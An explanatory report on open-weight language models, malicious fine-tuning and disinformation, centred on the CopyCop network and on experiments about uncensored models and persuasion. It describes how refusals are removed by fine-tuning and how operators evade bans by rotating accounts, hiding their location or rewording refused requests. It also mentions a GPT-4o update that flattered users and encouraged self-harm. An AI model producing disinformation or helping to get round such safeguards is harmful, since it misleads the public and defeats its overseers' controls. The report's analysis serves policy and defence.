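# Governing open-weight models that can be fine-tuned for disinformation

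## Open weights, fine-tuning and model cards explained

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best known are large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published some. Universities study them, companies build products on them, and the smaller ones run on a laptop. Propagandists use them too. According to *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), the operators of CopyCop, a network of pro-Russian websites that imitate news outlets, most likely used models from Meta's Llama 3 family to write their content. Anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model for a new purpose, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. Governing these models therefore mostly means deciding what to publish, after which tests, with what documentation and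 on what terms.

### What a download contains

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm has the network predict the next word in a vast collection of text and adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. The weights store what the model has learned about grammar, facts and style.

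OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of its two models has about 117 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 gibibytes, less than the storage of many phones. It runs on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes. Someone who has the model file can use the model offline, inspect and change its weights, and pass copies on.

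With most commercial models, by contrast, the weights stay on the company's servers. Customers send text and get text back through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software make the request. Some companies also let customers retrain a model through the API, but on the company's machines and within limits the company sets.

"Open-weight" is also a narrower term than "open source". Developers who publish weights usually withhold the training data and code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. Open-source licences also put few conditions on users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's Llama models fall short on both counts, with restrictive licences and no training code. The difference matters less for misuse than it might seem, because the weights alone are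 enough to repurpose a model.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data to change what it does. It works much like the original training but uses far less data, chosen more specifically. The data may be examples of the desired output, such as well-written medical notes, or pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid.

*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) describes a benign use of fine-tuning, to make a model produce less propaganda. The researchers first asked three ordinary models to write propaganda articles on given theses. Their detection software classed 99% of the articles from OpenAI's GPT-4o as propaganda, 99% of those from Mistral Small 3 and 77% of those from Llama 3.1. A standing instruction to GPT-4o not to produce such material made no difference. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, using one graphics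 processor, on about 1,000 pairs of articles. Each pair covered the same thesis, once as propaganda and once neutrally, and the training taught the model to prefer the neutral version. Afterwards it produced significantly less propaganda when asked for it. Malicious fine-tuning is the same process used for harmful aims.

Fine-tuning costs little because the model has already been trained. Training gpt-oss-120b from scratch took 2.1 million processor-hours, enough to occupy a thousand top-end chips for nearly three months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model builds on that training without paying for it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a run of thousands of training steps may take minutes and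 cost tens of dollars. That estimate does not apply to the very largest models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that merely running these takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now favours well-resourced actors.

Fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses as well as how skilled it is. Developers train their chat models to refuse certain requests, but those refusals depend on the same adjustable weights as everything else the model does, so later training can weaken them. People share the results as "uncensored" models. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data eroded them. Fine-tuning can also improve particular skills. A developer can make a general model better at reading X-rays or writing Swahili, and a propagandist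 could make a small, cheap one better at writing in a particular political voice. It is less clear how deep such changes go. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. If so, fine-tuning mostly brings out and redirects capabilities the model gained in its original training.

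Fine-tuning can also shift a model's behaviour in an unexpected direction, so the model's origin or intended audience is a poor guide to how it will behave. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four variants of Google's Gemma 3 on Russian disinformation narratives. The variant fine-tuned for Ukrainian use resisted the narratives least when the questions were in Russian, while Saiga, a variant for Russian users, rejected them most firmly in nearly all conditions.

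### What a developer loses on publication

According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a company that keeps its model on its own servers can update safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, revoke a user's access or shut the system down. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses all of these controls over copies that others hold. It does not see what people ask a downloaded model to write, and it has no account to ban. Users can remove filters that ship with the weights, and a corrected version helps only those who install it.

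Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to show that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading over 3 million times a month. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the gpt-oss models to bypass refusals, and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

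*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the release of model weights as having "no undo button". Websites that host models can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but motivated ones will find the file elsewhere. Even a restricted release can become public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, but the weights leaked within about a week (*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023). Timing therefore matters, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

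Users can also bypass closed models' safeguards with carefully written prompts, and can fine-tune some of these models for harmful purposes through their APIs. Some use of open models, meanwhile, could be monitored. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observe that many users rent open models from specialised hosting services, which know what model they are serving and could work with its developer on monitoring. When a model runs on a private computer, no hosting service is involved that could do this.

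### What openness provides

The features that remove control also produce the benefits, most plainly in research. Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally. To repeat an experiment, they need the same model to still be available, and companies regularly retire closed ones. Jose and colleagues could run their fine-tuning experiment because Llama 3.1 was downloadable. Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier, since auditors, journalists and regulators can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour without asking permission, though they may not do so.

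Open-weight models let hospitals and banks keep confidential records private by processing them on their own machines. They also let local teams work on weak performance in particular languages without waiting for the developer to find it worthwhile. For example, on a knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3% at its highest effort setting but scored only 62.4% in Yoruba.

Open weights also let smaller firms compete without paying for their own training run, and reduce the number of products that depend on a few companies' models and share their flaws. Kapoor and colleagues, who include staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, also argue that open models give others the power to decide what a model may say, which a closed developer keeps to itself. That appeals to anyone who distrusts a company's political judgement, but propagandists want the same freedom.

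These benefits have limits. Many research questions, such as where a model's biases come from, require the training data, which most developers withhold. Developers of open models generally do not receive the user feedback that helps improve closed models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models, so they had to estimate it from figures for open science and open-source software.

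### From closed to open

Models can be released with varying degrees of openness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, sorts the options into six levels based on releases between 2018 and 2022. The table follows this scheme and adds some newer examples.

| Release option | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Example |
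|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected outputs | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Larger or fuller versions over time | The timing of the next step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A chat window or similar interface | Servers, filters and accounts | Midjourney |
| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Servers, accounts and usage limits | GPT-3 at its first release |
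| Downloadable | The weights | Licence terms and any gate before the download | DeepSeek R1 |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | Almost nothing | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

More open release makes independent audits and research easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. The levels also overlap. Staged release describes how access changes over time and may end with a downloadable model, and a developer can put a gate, such as an identity check, in front of either a hosted or a downloadable model. Gates on downloads are imperfect because an approved user can send the file to someone else, but Solaiman still regards them as a useful barrier.

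A later paper, *Beyond Release* (2025), argues that what people can do with a model depends not only on its release category but also on whether they have the resources to run it, an interface they can use, and a model good enough for their task. A free chatbot may therefore help an unskilled propagandist more than an open-weight model so large that only a data centre can run it.

### Who handles a model after release

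Several parties may be involved between a model's training and someone reading its output. The developer trains the model and publishes the weights. An adapter fine-tunes the weights and often shares the resulting model, called a derivative, under a new name. A hosting platform stores and distributes the original and derivative models. Hugging Face, the main platform, listed more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025. A deployer uses a model, for example in a customer-service product or a network of fake news sites. One person can fill several of these roles, but a deployer without technical skill can also download an uncensored derivative that a stranger made for other reasons.

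Casper and colleagues note that open models are often modified many times in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who introduced a harmful behaviour and who should answer for it. Each party also has different means of acting: the developer can test the model before release, the platform can remove a listing, and only the deployer knows what the text is for.

The main document passed down this chain is the model card, which a developer or adapter publishes with a model to state its intended uses, limits, tests and risks. For closed products, companies often publish a "system card" instead, because safety depends on the whole service, including filters and monitoring. OpenAI said it used the term "model card" for gpt-oss because other people would build the systems around it and decide how to keep them safe. Part of a model card's purpose is therefore to tell adapters and deployers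 what the developer tested and which protections they would have to supply themselves.

### Disinformation, persuasion and influence operations

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive. Persuasion means changing what people think or do, whether by honest argument or trickery. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from rational persuasion, but disagree about the boundary between them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whether its messages are true or false.

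These terms overlap but do not mean the same thing. A government that uses fake local accounts to post accurate stories about a rival's corruption is running an influence operation without any false stories. A fabricated report that nobody believes is still disinformation. Some operations do not try to convince anyone, but flood a discussion with other topics so that an awkward story gets less attention. A test of how persuasive a model is will miss that use, and a fact-checker will not flag the true stories posted by fake accounts.

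Writing for any of these purposes takes ordinary skill with language, and a model that can write a good fundraising letter has most of what it needs. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad set of tests, includes one in which the model must advance a given narrative, and describes the task as reusing the core ability to paraphrase and follow directions about content. The devices that Jose and colleagues looked for, such as name-calling, loaded words, appeals to fear and flag-waving, are also common in speeches, advertisements and opinion columns.

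Dangerous knowledge about biological weapons is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can try to filter those out. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology texts and obtained models that still lacked that knowledge after extensive retraining. They suspect that filtering fails for propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. They did not test propaganda, but producing it appears to be a similar propensity. A developer who removed every persuasive or partisan text would also remove much of journalism, history and politics, which would make the model worse for everyone. Data for malicious fine-tuning are also easier to get for propaganda, because propagandists publish their work for free. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good data on biological threats could cost tens of thousands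 of dollars and require considerable expert help.

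## What influence operations have done with open models

CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of imitation news sites, is the best-documented case of an influence operation using open-weight models, but the evidence is much better for some parts of the story than for others. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the network, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Recorded Future sells intelligence on online threats and has tracked CopyCop since 2024. Russian military intelligence (the GRU) and a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise support Dougan. At a roundtable in Moscow in January 2025, he said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for access to its articles so that he could fine-tune Western language models towards the Russian government's view of events.

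### How CopyCop uses generated text

Recorded Future counted over 300 websites the network set up in 2025. Of these, 94 targeted Germany around its February election, at least 141 posed as French news outlets and 35 posed as American ones. Others used the branding of a made-up fact-checking organisation and published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before.

The operators prepare some of the sites' stories individually, such as a report, based on an almost certainly forged letter, that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had spent American aid on paying journalists to attack Donald Trump. Others come with deepfake videos of supposed whistleblowers. The operators use a language model mainly to rewrite large amounts of news from real outlets, which makes a site look like a working newspaper. Only six of the 35 American sites had carried one of the network's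 invented stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had published only rewritten news.

### How good the evidence is

CopyCop almost certainly publishes machine-written articles, because some of them still contain text left over from a language model. A supposed exclusive about Russian military plans ended with a note that the rewrite aimed to be clear and concise. An article from February 2025 included a disclaimer that the model could not visit websites and that its knowledge stopped in January 2023. For *Propaganda Forensics*, researchers in France collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites and found such leftovers on 50 of the sites. One article contained a ten-point checklist of the model's instructions, with confirmation that it had removed mentions of other media, condemned Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and spoken well of Vladimir Putin.

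The evidence that CopyCop runs models on its own machines is also strong. In March 2025, a web address tied to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models. In June, Dougan told French media that he hosted his own models, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, which runs models locally. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise built a server for its AI tools to avoid foreign hosting companies that would have blocked them. This evidence does not show which model wrote which article.

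The evidence that the models were uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 is weaker. Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama model at the roundtable. Recorded Future then compared the January 2023 date in the leftover text with the March 2023 cutoff of a small Llama model's training data, but conceded that models' output often gives the wrong cutoff date. It went on to pick out the two most popular uncensored versions on two download sites, but a model's popularity among all users is weak evidence that a particular user chose it. The company also calls the underlying model Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another.

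*Propaganda Forensics* contains an independent test of the identification, based on an earlier finding that language models asked to rewrite a text change machine-written prose less than human prose. The researchers had seven models rewrite both CopyCop's articles and articles from the French press. As expected, all three Llama models under suspicion changed CopyCop's articles less than the press articles. So did a Mistral model and another built on Mistral, which nobody had suspected, and the Mistral model showed the largest gap. The result is consistent with the use of Llama 3 but does not single it out, and the operators may have used Mistral models as well. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also concluded that the sites carried press articles reworked with AI, but did not name a model.

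The sanctions notice is the main public source for the GRU's role. In it, the US Treasury states that the GRU helped pay for the server, at least 100 websites and the rent of the apartment where the server stood. The Treasury published no underlying evidence and did not mention Dougan or any model in the notice. Recorded Future also cites Washington Post reporting that links Dougan's servers to the GRU. The funding claim is credible, but outsiders cannot check it.

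The claim that CopyCop fine-tuned a model on Russian state media has the least support. Dougan's words show that he wanted to do this and asked for the data, but Recorded Future's original account does not establish that TASS agreed or that anyone trained a model on its articles. *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, a later post on the company's blog, describes the models as fine-tuned on Russian state media but offers no new evidence. Fine-tuning is not needed to explain the articles' slant, since the leaked checklist shows operators getting it by simply instructing the model. If the models were identified correctly, people outside the operation did the fine-tuning that helped CopyCop, by removing Llama's refusals and publicly releasing the results.

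Those uncensored models may also have made the output less reliable. Recorded Future points out that the methods for removing refusals can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions, and thinks this probably contributed to the leftover notes and the operators' trouble getting articles in the fixed data format they asked for. However, it did not compare censored and uncensored models. The models it suspects are also small, which could cause the same mistakes, and the network had left similar notes in its articles when it used a commercial model.

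### What the move to open weights gained the operators

DCWeekly.org, an earlier site in the same Russian operation, posed as a Washington news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories almost word for word from a few websites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day the articles were reworded, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched a source. A note in one of the first reworded articles credited OpenAI's GPT-3. The sudden change let the researchers compare the site before and after it adopted AI.

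Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers compared it with the site's busier months, excluding a two-month lull just before the change that would have made the increase look larger. The range of topics also widened, from 0.29 to 0.45 on a measure of how many subjects an article mixes. When the operators copied articles, they were limited to outlets that already shared their slant. With a language model, they could take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant themselves. Leaked notes refer to instructions to be cynical about NATO and to favour Republicans. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

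Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawing on ten articles from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the website equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

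The study covers a single site, and the researchers acknowledge that something else may have changed there in September 2023. They had no figures for the operators' costs. Their survey measured how people reacted to an article they were shown, not how many people would have come across it. Still, the study is the best available evidence that a commercial model helped this operation publish more articles on more subjects, with the desired slant and no clear loss of persuasiveness.

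Nobody has made a similar comparison for the later move to self-hosted models, so there is no evidence that it made CopyCop's articles more numerous or more persuasive. The operators clearly gained independence, since they no longer had an account that OpenAI could close. Dougan also complained at the roundtable that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news, and called for training without Western bias. Open weights at least make such training possible. However, the operators had to maintain their own server and, if Recorded Future is right, accept more mistakes. Recorded Future lists the use of open models among "only marginal improvements" in the network's methods.

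### Other operations, open and closed

Only one other documented operation has been linked to specific open-weight models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

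Other reports that the user pasted in described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this. An open model may have done the work that ChatGPT had refused, but an organisation with hundreds of staff could also have written the plan itself. The results were poor. By the user's count, one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

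Another lead concerns fraud more than propaganda. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that Chinese-language accounts had used ChatGPT to refine a phishing system that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. It is unclear whether they meant to download the model or use DeepSeek's online service, where the developer could have stopped them.

Most documented operations have used closed models, often despite bans and blocks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts on its model Claude to write invented news for rural supporters of the Awami League party. Claude is blocked in Iran, so staff of Iranian propaganda institutions reached it using foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. When Claude refused parts of a project to manipulate Malaysian politics,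 the operators reworded their requests.

A ban does not necessarily drive an operator to open weights, and some operators have used one closed service after another. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation on Claude after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to someone whose work on ChatGPT the company had disrupted the year before.

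The table compares the cases and, where possible, gives each one's rating on the Breakout Scale, which ranks the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6. A category 1 operation stays on a single platform and fails to reach a real audience. A category 3 operation spreads among several communities on several platforms, and a category 4 operation has been picked up by mainstream media. The investigators assign the ratings themselves.

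| Operation | Models | Measured reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop, 2025 | Open: probably uncensored Llama 3, self-hosted | Routinely category 3 or 4, earlier category 5 | Recorded Future |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Open: DeepSeek and Qwen, by the user's account; closed: ChatGPT for editing reports | Under 150 of 50,000 posts drew over 300 shares or comments | OpenAI |
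| DCWeekly, 2023 | Closed: GPT-3 | Tens of thousands of social media users repeated one invented story; no figures for the rewritten news | Wack and colleagues |
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | Closed: ChatGPT | Top of category 3 | OpenAI |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles in Africa | Closed: ChatGPT, apparently some Gemini | Low category 4 | OpenAI |
| "Trolling Stone", defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Closed: ChatGPT | Low category 4 | OpenAI |
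| Russian state-media staff | Closed: Claude | From about 2,000 views for one post to text read on air | Anthropic |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Closed: Claude | Category 3 | Anthropic |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | Closed: Claude | Category 3 | Anthropic |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Closed: Claude | Category 3 | Anthropic |
| Commercial platform targeting Malaysia | Closed: Claude | Category 2 | Anthropic |
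| Campaign linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Closed: Claude | Category 2 | Anthropic |
| Political posts in Kenya | Closed: Claude | Category 1 | Anthropic |

CopyCop has the highest rating, but its open models probably had little to do with that. The rating reflects the network's invented stories and videos, which pro-Russian influencers spread. The generated text mostly filled the pages around them. "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" reached category 4 because news websites in Africa and Argentina published some of their articles.

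The operator of "Fish Food" generated seven posts for X with a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Because the same model and request produced every post, OpenAI concluded that follower count was the more likely explanation for the difference in views.

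### Why self-hosted use is hard to detect

As far as anyone knows, eleven of the thirteen operations in the table used only closed models. That ratio is a poor guide to what propagandists use, because most of the cases come from companies investigating their own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic can read suspicious requests, connect related accounts and see what a user tried after a refusal. Google Threat Intelligence Group also draws on what it learns from Gemini, along with its work on security breaches and its own research. No company holds such records for a model on a private server. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse.

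Self-hosted use has come to light only when someone made a mistake or talked. Careless editing, an exposed login page and an operator's interviews revealed CopyCop's use. In the Chinese case, a user ran internal reports about secret operations through an American chatbot. Someone who used only downloaded models, checked the text before publishing and kept quiet would have left none of this evidence.

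*Propaganda Forensics* flagged leftovers in 238 of the 2,646 CopyCop articles, or about 9%, which is fewer than the operation's reputation suggests. The figure is approximate because the researchers used another language model for the search and did not check its accuracy against human readers. They also warn that an article without leftovers may still be machine-written. Operators are also learning to hide signs of AI use. Those behind "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" took steps to keep long dashes out of their articles because readers have come to associate the dashes with AI.

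When an operation leaves no traces of the model it used, investigators have to identify the model from its writing style, which is slow and inconclusive. The rewriting test took an average of 95.5 GPU hours per model. It can only compare models that the researchers include, and it could not distinguish Llama from Mistral.

The record therefore probably understates the use of open models, but nobody can say by how much. Propagandists may be using them widely and carefully, or they may mostly prefer ChatGPT and Claude, which are easier to use and often better, and accept losing an account now and then. The published cases fit both possibilities. They may also overrepresent self-hosted operations that use small models, since a small model that fails to follow its instructions leaves more evidence than a large one that follows them.

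Investigators can find an influence operation even when they cannot find the model it uses. Recorded Future connected many of CopyCop's sites through shared servers, batches of domain registrations and throwaway email addresses. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell" after a lead from Meta, which removed the operation's Facebook pages. These methods work whichever model wrote the text, but they depend on websites and accounts that already exist. A company that runs its own model can sometimes intervene earlier, while the operator is still asking the model for a plan.

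## Experiments on fine-tuning, disinformation and built-in safeguards

Field reports cannot show what CopyCop gained from uncensored models, because nobody observed the same operators using the original models. Researchers can give both versions the same requests and compare the results, but few have done this for disinformation. Much of the evidence comes from closed models, or from comparisons between models that differ in more than their safeguards.

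### Willingness to write disinformation

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) reports a test of eight models for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Testers sent each model prompts meant to draw out misinformation, harmful content (such as help with crimes or weapons) and toxic language. One model was uncensored. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

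| Model | Weights | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huihui AI (uncensored) | Open | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 74.25% | 30.5% | 4.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 71.25% | 3.5% | 20.91% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 60.75% | 0.5% | 13.63% |
| Mistral-Medium | Closed | 47.25% | 11.78% | 10.91% |
| Grok-4-Fast | Closed | 34.25% | 3.75% | 7.73% |
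| GPT-5 | Closed | 17% | 0.25% | 14.77% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | 5.75% | 0% | 0.91% |

The uncensored model produced misinformation most often, but the ordinary version of DeepSeek-R1 came within six points of it and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro within nine. The gap was far wider for harmful content, where the uncensored model complied with 74.5% of prompts and no other model with more than 30.5%. Gemini and Qwen3 refused nearly all the harmful-content prompts but complied with most of the misinformation prompts. Their developers had apparently trained them much more thoroughly to refuse help with weapons than to refuse to write misinformation. If a model rarely refuses to write misinformation, a propagandist gains little by removing its refusals.

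The test cannot show how much the modification contributed, because the testers did not include the original version of the uncensored model. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia do not identify that original. "Huihui AI" is a publisher that has released uncensored versions of many models, and the originals of those models may differ as much as Qwen3 and GPT-5 do.

They also do not state how many prompts the testers used or how they judged whether a response was a success. The scores measure how models respond to attempts to trick them. Plain requests succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 48% for the most effective kind of trick. The scores probably also reflect more than a model's willingness to comply. The uncensored model, whose refusals had been removed, should have been the most willing to write toxic language, but four of the ordinary models did so more often. It may have misunderstood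 some of the more convoluted prompts.

Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security tools for AI, contributed to the report. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia are also advocates, since they urge Western governments to build influence tools from uncensored models. They describe an automated campaign against a heart medication that reached over 85,000 people in a week. Because they name no model and do not explain how the results were measured, the example is better read as an illustration than as evidence.

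The breakdown by subject, which the report gives for five models, is more useful because the models did worst on the subjects that influence operations write about most. All five did worst on war and conflict, and nearly all did second worst on politics. The uncensored model complied with 95% of prompts on war and conflict, compared with 75% on science and technology.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. In one study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that researchers had fine-tuned to remove virtually all its safeguards. In another, 814 people talked to the ordinary version.

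Both versions argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told them to. The fine-tuned version raised people's belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale and the ordinary version by 11.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards gained nothing here because they had not stopped it from arguing for the theory. The comparison has its own weaknesses, since the researchers recruited the two groups separately and relied on another model to judge whether GPT-4o had tried to persuade. But unlike the NATO centre's test, it compares a model with an altered version of the same model.

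Costello and colleagues then tested four newer models as their developers supplied them, and gave the models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%. More often it ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, and the average belief in the theory among people who talked to it fell by 14 points.

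All four models are closed, but they show that the effect of uncensoring a model depends on how often it refuses to begin with. Uncensoring could make a large difference to an open model that behaved like GPT-5.2, but one that behaved like Claude Opus 4.6 would have almost no refusals to remove. The results also make it hard to rank developers, because Claude 4 Sonnet was the most resistant model in the NATO centre's test, while its successor promoted conspiracy theories most readily. The tests used different tasks as well as different models, and a request for a false news story may trigger refusals that an instruction to win an argument does not.

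Removing safeguards matters more for requests that models do sometimes refuse. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade a second, which played a sceptical human, while a third judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. Their 600 topics ranged from harmless facts to joining a terrorist group. On harmful topics, GPT-4o refused 10–40% of the time before fine-tuning and 0–3% afterwards. Because the target was a model, the test shows whether models will try to persuade, but not whether their arguments would work on people. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o refused less than half the time, and Kowal and colleagues found that many other unmodified models, open and closed, were often willing to argue for harmful positions.

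An uncensored model therefore seems to comply only somewhat more often than an ordinary one with most of what a propagandist needs, since ordinary models rarely refuse to write politically slanted articles. It would probably help most with requests that state a hostile purpose, such as the plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi that ChatGPT refused to write.

### Persuasiveness

A model that complies with requests for disinformation is of little use to an operator if its text persuades nobody. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether extra training makes models more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared people's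 opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

Researchers tried two methods on the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. Persuasiveness rose by 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

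In the other method, the researchers left the Llama models' weights unchanged and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model drafted at least 12 replies and GPT-4o picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised persuasiveness by 2.32 points on average. The small Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

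Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably conclude that people with limited computing power could turn a small open model into a highly persuasive one. In their experiment, however, the gain came from a closed model that picked the open model's replies, not from fine-tuning the open model itself. The researchers had fine-tuned the closed model on OpenAI's servers, where the company could in principle have noticed and stopped them. An operator could presumably train an open model to pick the replies instead, though the experiment did not test this.

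The data is the harder part to copy. The researchers had data from tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions they had measured before and after, and a propagandist without a survey panel has no comparable data. The researchers have published their replication materials, which may make the work easier for others to copy.

The gain may also be smaller for the models people usually download. To compare model sizes fairly, the researchers made their own chat versions of Llama from a public set of conversations. When they applied the same reply-picking to models that OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, it added only 0.63 points on average. They suspect that such models write more consistent replies, so picking among them makes less difference. Meta's own chat models have also been trained extensively, so they too might gain less than the 2.32 points.

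The finding that ordinary fine-tuning failed also comes from one training method and one family of models. Someone might do better with more data, or by training the weights directly on the predictions of the reply-picking model. But this experiment does not support the idea that a propagandist can make an open model more persuasive simply by fine-tuning it on successful propaganda. Fine-tuning could still be useful for other reasons, such as giving a model a consistent political voice.

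An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points without any training, about the same gain as reply-picking gave the Llama models. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. The developers' own training mattered more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, against 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. A developer that publishes a generally better chat model may therefore increase propagandists' persuasiveness by more than they could themselves.

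Adapting arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

### Facts, falsehoods and speed

Models persuade largely by supplying many factual claims, whether or not the claims are true. In the *Levers* experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Picking the most persuasive replies also made the Llama models less accurate, by 2.2 percentage points, but the inaccuracy itself did not appear to increase persuasion. When told to use made-up information, the large Llama model made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

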